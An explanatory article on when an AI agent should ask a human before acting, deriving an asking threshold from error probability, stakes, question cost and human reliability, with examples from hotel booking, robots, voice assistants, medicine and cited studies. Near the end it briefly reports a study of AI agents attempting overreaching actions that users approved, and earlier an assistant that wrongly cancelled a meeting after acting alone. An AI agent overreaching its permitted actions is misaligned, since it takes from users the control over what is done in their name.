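# How often an AI agent should ask a human: the effect of stakes, human reliability and agent competence

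## When does a question to a human pay?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Before each action, it can rely on its own judgment or ask the person. Its ask rate is the share of decisions on which it asks. An agent that asks too rarely makes mistakes that a short question would have prevented, while one that asks about everything leaves the person doing much of the work. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, provides a rule for balancing these problems, most of which was developed decades before language models.

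Suppose a user tells an agent to book a non-refundable hotel room for "next Friday". The agent reads this as the Friday of next week, but plenty of people would mean the one three days away. It can book the room, or it can ask which date the user has in mind. Four quantities decide which is better:

- e, the error probability: the chance that the agent's own choice is wrong.
- L, the stakes: the loss if a wrong action goes through, here the price of a useless room.
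- c, the cost of asking: the user's time and attention for one question, plus the delay.
- r, the residual error: the chance that the outcome is still wrong after the user has answered, perhaps because the user misremembers the date.

L and c have to be in the same unit. Dollars will do here.

### From costs to a threshold

If the agent books at once, it loses L with probability e, so acting costs eL on average. If it asks, the user pays c for certain and the agent still books the wrong room with probability r, so asking costs c + rL. Asking is cheaper when

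eL > c + rL

and dividing both sides by L gives

e > r + c/L.

The right-hand side is the asking threshold, e*. The agent does better to ask whenever its chance of error lies above it.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of having the wrong Friday (e = 0.10), the user's answer leaves a 2% chance of error (r = 0.02), a question costs $2 of the user's time (c = 2) and the room costs $50 (L = 50). The threshold for asking is r + c/L = 0.02 + 2/50 = 0.06, and e is above it, so the agent should ask. On average, booking without asking costs 0.10 × $50 = $5, while asking costs $2 + 0.02 × $50 = $3. Regret is the extra cost of the choice made over the best available choice, so an agent that books without asking has a regret of $2.

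The threshold depends on c and L only through their ratio, c/L, so doubling both the price of a question and the price of the room leaves it the same. If the threshold exceeds 1, no amount of doubt justifies a question. With c = 2 and r = 0.02, this happens when the stakes fall below about $2.04. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves both the rule and this limiting case for software that reads invoices and bank statements and can send a doubtful figure to a human reviewer.

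For simplicity, the derivation assumes that a mistake does the same harm whether it started with the agent or the user, that the agent follows the answer, and that the answer is a piece of information, such as a date. Asking someone to approve a finished proposal is different and has its own error rates. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, scores requests for permission separately from requests for missing information.

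Residual error need not be fixed either. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates a robot that has failed at a task and must pick a repair. Measured in retries, a wrong repair adds 10 to the robot's total and a question adds 3. The human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, so r is 0.05 + 0.15e, which rises as that diagnosis becomes less reliable. Under the rule, the robot should then ask when e is above about 0.41. If its diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected total is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% the totals are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should make the repair without asking.

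### The same rule as a minimum confidence

Many researchers write the rule in terms of the agent's confidence, 1 − e. The agent needs a confidence of at least 1 − e* to act without asking, which is 0.94 for the hotel room. Anything that lowers the asking threshold, e*, raises the confidence the agent needs.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies an agent that predicts a human's decision and then either acts on its prediction or escalates the case to the human. The human's own preference counts as the right answer, so residual error is zero by construction and only the penalties for acting wrongly and for escalating matter. If the penalty for a wrong action is four times the penalty for an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% confident. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues,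 2026), each question is worth one point, and the model can consult an expert of stated accuracy for a fee. With an 80% accurate expert and a total fee of 0.1 points, consulting raises the expected score when the model's confidence is below 0.70. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) obtains the rule for a small language model that can pass its task to a larger one, whose failure rate replaces residual error.

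| Work | Ask when confidence is below | Asking threshold e* |
|---|---|---|
| Lonkar | 1 − residual error − c/L | r + c/L |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | 1 − c/L | c/L, with r = 0 |
| You and colleagues | expert's accuracy − fees | expert's error rate + fees, with L = 1 |
| Shaikh, at the last step of a task | larger model's accuracy − c/L | larger model's error rate + c/L |

The two conventions are easy to mix up. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju link a preference for escalating to a lower threshold in their introduction but to a higher one in their results. Only the second reading fits their formula.

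### Where the rule comes from

Pathak and Krishna call the threshold classical and credit it to Ronald Howard, whose work on the value of information dates from 1966. The value of a piece of information is the most a decision maker should pay to have it before choosing. For the hotel room, an infallible answer would remove the whole expected loss of 0.10 × $50 = $5, so it is worth $5. The user's fallible answer removes (e − r)L = 0.08 × $50 = $4 of that loss, so it is worth buying at a price of $2.

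Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this reasoning to software assistants. It describes LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment. Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and had LookOut pick the option with the highest expected value. LookOut therefore does nothing below one probability threshold, acts above a higher one, and asks in between. Asking is best in the middle range because a needless question annoys less than an unwanted appointment window, and a question only adds a step for a user who does want the appointment. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so LookOut then needs a higher probability before it acts.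 The act-or-ask rule leaves out the option of doing nothing because the user has already assigned the task.

LookOut had one question to ask, but an agent with a longer job has to choose among many. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, a 2010 paper by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, gives a way to calculate the value of each question. The agent, which might be a robotic vehicle whose operator cannot watch it all the time, holds a probability distribution over how the world works and what the operator values. For every possible answer to a question, the agent computes the best plan given that answer and how much better it is than the current plan. The average of these improvements, weighted by how likely each answer is, is the question's expected myopic gain. The agent asks its best question only if the gain exceeds the penalty for asking. A question has no value if every possible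 answer would leave the plan unchanged, however unsure the agent may be.

"Myopic" means that the agent treats this question as its last chance to learn anything, an assumption the simple rule shares. In a small simulated grid, Cohn and colleagues let the agent hold its question until the answer could change its next move. For questions about what its actions would do, the average gain rose from 0.715 to 0.869. For questions about which places were rewarding, waiting made no difference. An agent that expects to learn more from its next few steps may therefore benefit from waiting to ask. Their agent also assumed that every answer was correct. A follow-up the next year, *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* by Cohn, Durfee and Singh, added a parameter for noise in the operator's answers, which roughly corresponds to r.

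### Threshold and ask rate

The threshold e* applies to a single decision, and the ask rate is the share of cases in a workload whose e is above e*. Lonkar uses the complement, coverage, which is the share of cases the system handles alone.

An agent handling 100 hotel bookings with the costs above might face an error probability e of 0.01 in 70 clear requests, 0.10 in 20 others and 0.30 in the last 10. With a threshold of 0.06, it asks the user in 30 of them. If its users are vaguer and the split is 40, 40 and 20, it asks in 60, although the threshold is the same. The threshold can also change without changing the ask rate. If the room in the original bookings costs $100 instead of $50, the threshold falls to 0.04, but no booking has an error probability between 0.04 and 0.06, so the ask rate stays at 30%.

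An ask rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of how cautious an agent is. To measure the threshold, an experimenter has to know or control how hard the cases are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied the accuracy with each case, in a short note from a simple statistical predictor, for example that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 won approval. They plotted how often each of eight models escalated at each accuracy, and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. All eight escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their rates differed widely at the same accuracy, which case difficulty cannot explain.

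Difficulty also depends on the agent. In the robot study, a purpose-built classifier identified the cause of a dropped object from force readings 99% of the time, while no method that used only camera images exceeded 55%. A robot that relies on its camera should therefore set e from its own record with such failures, and its question isn't wasteful just because a better-equipped machine could have answered it.

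### When the agent misjudges its own error

The agent never observes e, so the rule is only as good as the agent's estimate of it. An agent is calibrated when its stated chance of error matches how often it is wrong. For example, if a calibrated agent gives each of many bookings a 10% chance of error, about 10% of them turn out wrong. An overconfident agent underestimates e and acts when it should ask.

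If the hotel agent underestimates every error probability by 0.05, it puts the risk for the doubtful Friday at 5%, books the room and incurs the $2 of regret. The bias has the same effect as raising its threshold from 0.06 to 0.11. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in their model, expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. Large misjudgments cost the most. An agent that estimates a 2% risk when the true risk is 30% acts at an expected cost of $15, when asking would have reduced it to $3. Shaikh derives a bound on the extra cost that depends on how badly calibrated the agent's estimate is, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated decision rule.

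Overconfidence is common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it received no accuracy note. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Averages can hide such errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The usual measure, expected calibration error, prevents some of this cancelling by grouping cases by stated confidence. It takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of cases that were right, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Lonkar adds that the confidence has to be about the thing the agent will act on. Software can assign high confidence to every digit in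 an amount and still put the amount in the wrong column.

Calibration is necessary for the rule to work, but a calibrated agent can still be useless at choosing when to ask. In the first set of 100 bookings, the average error probability is 0.057. An agent that reported 0.057 for every booking would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never ask, because 0.057 is just under the threshold. Its mistakes would cost $285 on average, while asking every time would cost $300. An agent that can tell the clear requests from the vague ones acts on 70, asks about the other 30 and pays $125, so nearly all the saving comes from telling the two kinds of request apart.

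### What the rule predicts

Economists use the name comparative statics for working out how the best choice moves when one quantity changes and the rest stay fixed. It suits experiments on asking, because an experimenter seldom knows what a minute of someone's attention is worth but can easily make a question dearer or a mistake more expensive and watch which way the ask rate goes. As the $100 room showed, a small change may leave the ask rate where it was; what should not happen is a move in the wrong direction. Five predictions are open to test:

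- Higher stakes shrink c/L and pull the threshold down towards r, so the agent should ask more.
- A less reliable human means a larger r and a threshold that rises by the same amount, so the agent should ask less.
- A more competent agent faces the same threshold with fewer cases above it, so on the same work it should ask less.
- A dearer question raises the threshold, most of all where the stakes are low, so the agent should ask less.
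- If frequent questions wear down the human's attention until approval becomes rubber-stamping, that is, approving without checking, each question also lowers the worth of later answers, and the agent should ask less often than the rule for a single question implies.

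## How should asking change as stakes rise?

The stakes affect the asking threshold, r + c/L, only through c/L, the cost of a question divided by the possible loss. With the earlier hotel figures, c = 2 and r = 0.02, the threshold is 0.12 for a $20 room, 0.03 for a $200 room and 0.021 for a $2,000 room. The first tenfold rise in price lowers the threshold by 0.09, and the second lowers it by only 0.009. However expensive the room, the threshold never falls below r, or 0.02.

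### Where the floor comes from

A voice assistant faces the same choice when it is unsure what it heard. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct action a value of 1 and deducts 0.3 for asking a question. The assistant needs 85% confidence to act without asking if a wrong action does damage of 1 and is easy to reverse, and 97% if it does damage of 10 and is irreversible. An error loses the value of the correct action as well as doing the damage, so L is 2 in the first case and 11 in the second, and the asking thresholds are 0.3/2 = 0.15 and 0.3/11 = 0.027.

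Several small doubts can together keep the assistant below a threshold like the second one. The assistant must have heard the command correctly, and the speaker must have the authority to give it and have meant it for the assistant. If the assistant is 95% sure of each, and the three are independent, it is only 86% sure of all three, which is just enough to read out the weather but far too little to place an order.

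The threshold in their model has no floor, even though some questions fail because users mishear, answer vaguely or leave. After a failed question the assistant does nothing, so the user loses the benefit of the task but avoids the damage of a wrong action. That loss matters less as the possible damage grows. If one question in five fails, and leaving a request undone carries no further penalty, the threshold for the irreversible action is 0.045 instead of 0.027, but it still falls towards zero as the damage increases. The formula r + c/L has a floor because the agent acts on wrong answers.

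Pathak and Krishna's robot gets both kinds of bad reply. They fixed the penalty for a wrong repair at 10 and tried penalties of 1, 3, 6 and 10 for asking a question. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so their results also show how asking should change as stakes rise. If the penalty for asking stays at 3, the robot should never ask when the penalty for a wrong repair is also 3. It should ask when its confidence is below 0.24 if that penalty is 5, below 0.59 if it is 10, and below 0.82 if it is 30. At still higher penalties, the confidence needed to act without asking levels off at about 0.94, because 5% of the human's replies name a wrong cause.

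### How much the ask rate moves

As the $100 room showed, a lower threshold raises the ask rate only if there are cases for it to catch. When L rises by a dollar, the threshold falls by about c/L², and the agent starts asking about the cases in that narrow strip. Write f(e*) for the density of cases at the threshold, meaning how thickly they lie there. The ask rate then rises by about

f(e*) × c/L²

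per dollar. Suppose the error probabilities in a workload are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, which makes the density 5 throughout:

| Stakes L | Threshold e* | Ask rate | Rise in ask rate per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.12 | 40% | 2.5 percentage points |
| $50 | 0.06 | 70% | 0.4 points |
| $200 | 0.03 | 85% | 0.025 points |
| $2,000 | 0.021 | 89.5% | 0.00025 points |

Risk is less evenly spread in real workloads, so the number of questions can rise in steps. In the first set of 100 bookings, where the error probabilities were 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30, the agent should ask about none of them when the room costs less than about $7, 10 of them when it costs between that and $25, and 30 of them at any higher price. An experimenter who compared $50 rooms with $5,000 rooms would see no change in how often the agent asks, even though it was behaving correctly.

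Using one fixed threshold for every action is still a mistake, as Lonkar points out for financial documents, because the stakes for the same item can vary greatly with its use. A misread date does little harm in a search index but a lot when it sets a filing deadline.

### When the agent is more accurate than the human

The agent never asks about the 70 clear bookings, because it has a 1% chance of error on each, while the user's answer leaves a 2% chance. Asking therefore costs c + (r − e)L more than acting, and this difference grows with the stakes, from $2.50 for a $50 room to $22 for a $2,000 room.

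The agent gains nothing by asking anyway and ignoring bad answers if there are two possible dates and the agent and the user make their mistakes independently. The agent is right and the user wrong in 1.98% of cases (0.99 × 0.02), and the reverse holds in 0.98% (0.01 × 0.98). When they disagree, the agent is right about two times in three, so it should keep its own date whatever the user replies, and the $2 is wasted. This would not hold if the user could also say how sure they were. It also does not apply where the user's wish defines the right answer, as in the experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, because r and the floor are then both zero.

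A related result concerns when to hand a task to an agent in the first place. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, compare an agent that carries out a task with a chat assistant that only helps the user do it. They derive an "agency threshold", the success rate at which the agent becomes the better choice:

R* = R_chat + K/C_f

Here R_chat is the success rate with the chat assistant, K is the agent's extra cost in time and interruptions, and C_f is the average cost of a failure. If the agent succeeds 97% of the time against 95% for chat, and costs $1 more per task, it is worth using once a failure costs more than $50. The formula has the same form as the asking rule, but the agent replaces the human as the option that costs more and fails less. Under both rules, high stakes favour the more reliable option and make its extra cost matter less.

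### Mistakes the user can undo

So far L has been the full price of a mistake, but many mistakes come to light in time. Suppose someone notices the error with probability v and then pays u to undo it. The effective loss is

vu + (1 − v)L.

With L = $2,000, v = 0.9 and u = $20, the expected damage of a mistake is $18 + $200 = $218. The chance to undo a mistake cuts its expected damage by almost 90%, but raises the asking threshold only from 0.021 to 0.029, because both thresholds are close to the floor.

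Nearly all of the $218 comes from the one mistake in ten that nobody notices. Making the repair free would reduce the effective loss only to $200. Increasing v to 0.99 would reduce it to about $40 and raise the threshold to 0.07. A cancellation button is therefore a weak reason to stop asking unless somebody is very likely to notice the mistake before the button stops working.

### The value of not acting yet

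Irreversibility also matters apart from the size of the loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied permanent decisions such as developing a tract of wild land. The benefits of preserving the land are uncertain now but will become clearer with time. A planner who waits to learn them before choosing does at least as well on average as one who must pick the option with the best average outcome now. The difference is the option value of leaving the land alone for now.

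The hotel agent can face the same problem. Suppose the date is clear, but there is a 20% chance that a client will cancel the trip, and the client will decide on Monday. The room is worth $150 to the user if the trip goes ahead and nothing otherwise. It costs $50 today, non-refundable, and $55 on Monday. Booking today yields 0.8 × $150 − $50 = $70 on average, while waiting yields 0.8 × ($150 − $55) = $76. Waiting has an option value of $11 because it gives the user a 20% chance of avoiding a useless $55 room. After subtracting the $5 price rise, the user is $6 better off on average.

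Asking is worth nothing here because the user knows no more about the client's plans today than the agent does. Waiting is worth $6, so an agent that can only act or ask would miss the best choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe option value as a conditional value of information, meaning what the news is worth to someone who has not yet acted, which is never smaller than the ordinary value of information. In the hotel case, the news is worth $11 to an agent that has held off, but only $6 to one that could also have booked today.

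Option value can reverse a decision based on expected benefits alone. Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example of a remote part of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it, yet the option value was $0.33 billion. Development should start now only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

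An irreversible action can still be the right choice. If the hotel will charge $65 on Monday, waiting yields $68 and the agent should book today. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reminded a critic that Arrow and Fisher had already made this point. Fisher and Hanemann also distinguished cases in which only acting brings the information, such as drilling a test well to find out whether there is oil. In those cases, uncertainty strengthens the case for a small first step. Delay also gains nothing if the uncertainty will not resolve, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes. When the agent can choose how much to do, rather than all or nothing, the result needs further conditions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that it holds when information becomes more valuable the more flexibility the decision maker has kept.

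For a voice assistant, the useful delay may be less than a second. Someone who says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" corrects the order before the assistant could ask a question. Latif and colleagues propose that the assistant keep listening as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the delay. In a simulation of a simpler version, which waits only before risky actions, the assistant acted too early on 2.4% of corrected commands, down from 38.6%, with 0.44 seconds of added delay.

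### Emergencies

The prediction that higher stakes call for more questions assumes that the cost of asking stays put while L grows. In an emergency it doesn't. Suppose a disk is failing and the agent must choose between two ways of rescuing the data, one of which will destroy it. There is a 15% chance that the disk dies while the agent waits for an answer. Asking now costs c, plus 0.15L for the data lost while waiting, plus 0.85 × 0.02L for wrong answers that arrive in time. The threshold becomes

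0.167 + c/L.

For data worth $2,000, asking is worthwhile only if the agent's doubt exceeds 16.8%, eight times the threshold without time pressure. An agent with 10% doubt should act without asking, because its expected loss is $200 and asking would cost $336. At 10% doubt, asking is never worthwhile, however valuable the data.

Higher stakes still lower the threshold for asking here, but its minimum is much higher. They raise the threshold instead if the burden of asking, c, grows proportionally faster than the stakes, L, so that c/L rises with L. This can happen when the most serious cases are also the most urgent.

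If an engine alert sounds during an aircraft's take-off, the pilot has one or two seconds to decide whether to abort. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and continue above it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reports a model that compares the expected losses from letting the pilot or the computer decide, allowing for false alerts and for a pilot who misreads the situation or hesitates. In this model, the pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate. In between, it depends on the situation. A crash would be a disaster at either speed, but near V1 there is no time to consult anyone.

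Inagaki also describes a compromise used in combat aircraft. When the system predicts a collision with the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up, and it takes control only if the pilot does not respond. This gives an attentive human the chance to act without making safety depend on a reply.

A fixed time limit on waiting for a reply is not enough by itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group. At first, an assistant waited indefinitely after asking its user a question, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let it act on its own after five minutes without a reply, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. They solved this by planning a sequence of steps in advance, weighing how likely the user was to reply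 by a given time against the growing disruption from waiting. The assistant could also postpone the meeting for 15 minutes, which inconvenienced everyone slightly but avoided both a wrong cancellation and leaving the others waiting indefinitely.

Waiting is also less harmful if the agent has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to notifying the human, using the human's time and each period of delay, with a higher penalty per period for urgent tasks. While it waits, the agent can continue with any part of the task that does not depend on the answer. An agent with plenty of such work can do better by asking sooner, because the reply may arrive before the agent needs it. Asking early may therefore make sense for an urgent task if some work can continue in the meantime.

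### Risk-averse users and misjudged stakes

The rule minimises the average loss, but people often fear a large loss more than the average suggests. This risk aversion works like an increase in L. If losing $50 feels as bad to a user as losing $100 would to someone who cares only about averages, the hotel threshold falls from 0.06 to 0.04. Risk aversion doesn't remove the floor, because when the agent is more accurate than the human, acting is less likely to end badly and also saves the cost of the question. Even the most cautious user should then prefer that the agent act. Option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The $6 gain from waiting until Monday is an average gain, with no adjustment for risk aversion.

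Misjudging the stakes is a more practical worry, and underestimating them is far more costly than overestimating them. Suppose the agent has a 10% doubt about an action with $2,000 at stake but thinks only $20 is at stake. It acts at an expected loss of $200, when asking would have cost $42, so its regret is $158. If it mistakes a $20 matter for a $2,000 one, it asks at a cost of $2.40, when acting would have cost $2, so its regret is 40 cents. An agent that is unsure of the stakes should therefore lean towards a high estimate, although treating every action as high-stakes would use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. Alpay and Alpay recommend a low estimate of the cost of failure, which is consistent with this advice because both favour caution. In their comparison a low estimate makes it harder to justify using the agent, while in the asking rule it would make it easier for the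 agent to act alone.

The estimate of an action's risk can be rough. Latif and colleagues note that designers can often describe that risk only in words such as "hard to undo", so they built a decision rule that accepts graded risk levels. In their simulation, taking risk into account cut wrong high-risk actions from 1.4% to at most 0.05%, and to at most 0.3% when the inputs were miscalibrated. On recorded audio, removing the risk level made such errors five times as common.

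## How reliable must the human be?

Whether a human is worth asking depends on how much better the human's answer is than the agent's own choice. Subtracting r from both sides of the rule e > r + c/L gives

e − r > c/L.

The left-hand side is the reliability gap, which is how much asking a question lowers the chance of error. Multiplying this gap by the stakes gives the most a question can be worth, (e − r)L.

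Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and the human 92%, so the gap between their error rates is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. With $100 at stake, asking the human is worth at most $2. If a question costs $3, the agent should act alone even though the human is more accurate. If the agent is right only 50% of the time and the human 70%, the gap is 0.20 and asking is worth up to $20, ten times as much as in the first case, even though this human is less accurate.

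When the human is only slightly more reliable than the agent, small changes in the human's reliability matter a great deal. If the 92% human's reliability falls to 91%, the question loses half its value, and at 89% asking does harm. The same one-point fall for the 70% human only lowers the question's value from $20 to $19.

### When the human can only approve or reject

An agent that asks for permission shows the human a proposed action, which the human accepts or rejects. The human can now go wrong in two ways, by passing a wrong action or by blocking a right one, and a single residual error no longer describes both. Three new quantities replace it:

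- d, the catch rate: the probability that the human rejects a wrong action.
- f, the false objection rate: the probability that the human rejects a right action.
- M, the loss from blocking a right action.

Rejecting a wrong action is assumed to cost nothing beyond the question itself. Acting without asking still costs eL on average. If the agent asks, the user pays c. A wrong action then slips through with probability e(1 − d), and the human blocks a right one with probability (1 − e)f. Asking is cheaper when

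eL > c + e(1 − d)L + (1 − e)fM.

Collecting the terms in e gives

e > (c + fM)/(dL + fM).

Suppose the hotel user rejects 80% of wrong bookings and 5% of right ones, and rejecting a right booking costs $20 because the user ends up in a more expensive room. For the $50 room and a $2 question, the threshold for asking is (2 + 1)/(40 + 1) = 0.073. If the booking has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected cost is $5 for acting and $3.90 for asking, so the agent should ask.

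The basic rule is a special case in which the user supplies the date instead of judging a proposed one, and is wrong with probability r whatever date the agent had in mind. That user corrects a wrong date with probability 1 − r and spoils a right one with probability r, so d = 1 − r and f = r. A spoiled booking wastes the whole room, so M = L. The denominator then becomes L and the threshold becomes r + c/L.

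Medicine has used the approval formula for decades. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give it as the probability of disease above which a doctor should test a patient before deciding on treatment. Illness corresponds to a wrong action, and treatment to blocking it. The catch rate is the test's sensitivity, and the false objection rate is one minus its specificity. They credit the threshold to Pauker and Kassirer (1980) and trace the underlying calculation to Peirce's 1884 paper on tornado forecasts.

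### High stakes and the option of dropping the action

How the threshold behaves at high stakes depends on whether M grows with L. With the same user and a $2 question:

| Stakes L | Threshold if M stays at $20 | Threshold if M equals L |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.073 | 0.106 |
| $500 | 0.0075 | 0.064 |
| $5,000 | 0.00075 | 0.059 |

If M is fixed, the numerator c + fM stays constant while the denominator grows with L, so the threshold tends to zero. If M equals L, dividing the numerator and denominator by L gives (c/L + f)/(d + f), which tends to f/(d + f), here 0.05/0.85 = 0.059.

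If a human mistakenly objects to deleting old files, the files stay on the disk for another day, however valuable they are. If a bid is due within the hour, a needless block does as much damage as a mistake, because sending nothing and sending the wrong version both lose the contract. The basic rule sets a minimum for the human's reliability because it assumes that the damage is equal, as it is with the bid.

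A threshold near zero doesn't mean that asking is the best response to every doubt above it. The agent can also drop the action without asking, at an average cost of (1 − e)M. Böttcher and Felder's medical equivalent is treating a patient without a test because illness is already likely enough. In the agent's terms, dropping the action beats asking when

e > ((1 − f)M − c)/((1 − f)M + (1 − d)L).

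For the $50 room, with M at $20, this second threshold is 0.59. With $5,000 at stake, it falls to 0.017. At 10% doubt, dropping the $5,000 action costs $18 on average, while asking costs $102.90, because the user lets one in five wrong actions through. When a block is cheap and a mistake is very expensive, dropping the action is better than asking a user this careless.

The two thresholds also show when approval is pointless. Böttcher and Felder find that a test is most valuable where treating and not treating look equally good. For an agent, the value of a question at that point, before subtracting its price, is

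(d − f) × LM/(L + M).

This comes to $10.71 for the $50 room. Asking a human who rejects right actions as often as wrong ones has no value, whatever the stakes.

### Free questions that do harm

If c is zero, the threshold is fM/(dL + fM), which is above zero whenever the human sometimes objects wrongly. When the chance of error is below this threshold, asking makes the outcome worse on average, even if the user doesn't mind answering. For example, suppose one of the clear bookings has a 1% chance of error and blocking a right booking costs the full $50. Acting without asking loses 50 cents on average. Asking cuts the expected loss from wrong bookings to 10 cents but adds about $2.48 from blocked right bookings, because the user objects to 5% of right bookings and 99% of these bookings are right.

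People can make an accurate system's results worse in this way. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a prediction from a fictitious AI model, which was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Human involvement either worsened the model's performance or made no difference. People went against the model more when it expressed high confidence, especially when it predicted a lie. If an agent's confidence is well calibrated, a reviewer with this habit will object most to the actions that are most likely to be right.

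Lie detection is an unfavourable test of human review because people do little better than chance at it unaided. A user is much better able to judge their own hotel dates. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which a model was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its judgements.

### Minimising cost or meeting a target

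So far the agent has minimised average cost, which requires assigning a cost to each mistake. An organisation may instead set a target, such as getting 97% of bookings right, and try to meet it at the lowest average cost. These two aims can require opposite responses to a less reliable human.

In the earlier example of 100 bookings, 70 have an error probability of 0.01, 20 have one of 0.10, and 10 have one of 0.30. The user supplies the date, a question costs $2, and the room costs $50.

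| Residual error r | Questions that minimise cost | Fewest questions that get 97% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.07 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.08 | 10 | target out of reach |

As the user's error rate r rises from 0.02 to 0.07, the cost-minimising threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.11, and the agent using it stops asking about the 20 moderately doubtful bookings. To get below 3 expected mistakes, the agent with the 97% target has to ask about 14 of them, because its original ten questions now leave 3.4 instead of 2.9. Each extra question costs $2 and saves only 0.03 × $50 = $1.50, so by insisting on 97%, the organisation is behaving as if a mistake cost at least $67. At r = 0.08, even asking about all 30 doubtful bookings leaves 3.1 expected mistakes, and asking about the clear ones would increase that number.

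Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply the target-meeting approach to real agent outputs. Their method, READY, finds the cheapest amount of human review that brings an agent and its reviewers up to a required reliability. They tested it on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, such as deciding whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence, and verdicts below a cut-off went to human review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

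(share kept × agent's accuracy on those cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate).

The researchers chose each cut-off using half the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and tested it on the other half. They assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of cases correctly, rather than having clinicians review them, and repeated the analysis with other success rates. Each rate gave 496 policies, one for every combination of 16 systems and 31 targets.

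Lowering the human reviewers' assumed success rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases under review from 53.0% to 76.3%. With perfect reviewers, the average would have been 38.9%. At a success rate of 0.90, some systems could still handle part of the work alone when the reliability target was 0.85, the highest tried. At 0.80, no system could do so when the target was above 0.775, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a human.

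The size of the effect depended on the agent. At a target of 76%, the same drop in reviewer success raised GPT-5.4's review share from 39.2% to 68.8%, while Claude Opus 5's stayed at 22.4%. An agent's review share moves in jumps because the cut-off can fall only between the agent's stated confidence levels, and some agents used only a handful.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the US food-assistance programme, also found that fewer jurisdictions reached a fixed target when reviewers were less reliable. In the simulation, AI flags suspect cases and staff try to correct them, which takes time even when they fail. With a combination of AI flags and ordinary review, 27 jurisdictions reached the target when staff corrected every real error that the AI flagged, and 24 did when staff corrected 60% of them.

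How much human reliability affects the ask rate depends on whose mistakes the target includes. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) maximises the share of work that AI completes, subject to a limit on the error rate among the answers the AI releases. The limit excludes answers that go to a human, so a less reliable human would not change the ask rate, even though more of the final answers would be wrong. Lonkar minimises expected cost, subject to limits on critical errors and on the share of cases that reviewers have time to check. If no threshold satisfies every limit, Lonkar would not let the system process documents on its own.

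### Why human reliability is hard to know

A human's overall accuracy is a poor estimate of r, because the agent asks only about the cases it finds hard. Someone who is right 92% of the time overall may do considerably worse on those cases, particularly if human and agent tend to make the same mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers' success may change with the cut-off, since changing it changes the mix of cases they see.

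The same problem affects catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were shown under one permission set-up and 66.8% under another. In the second, participants had written rules beforehand and saw only the actions those rules referred to them. The higher rate could therefore reflect harder cases as well as less careful checking.

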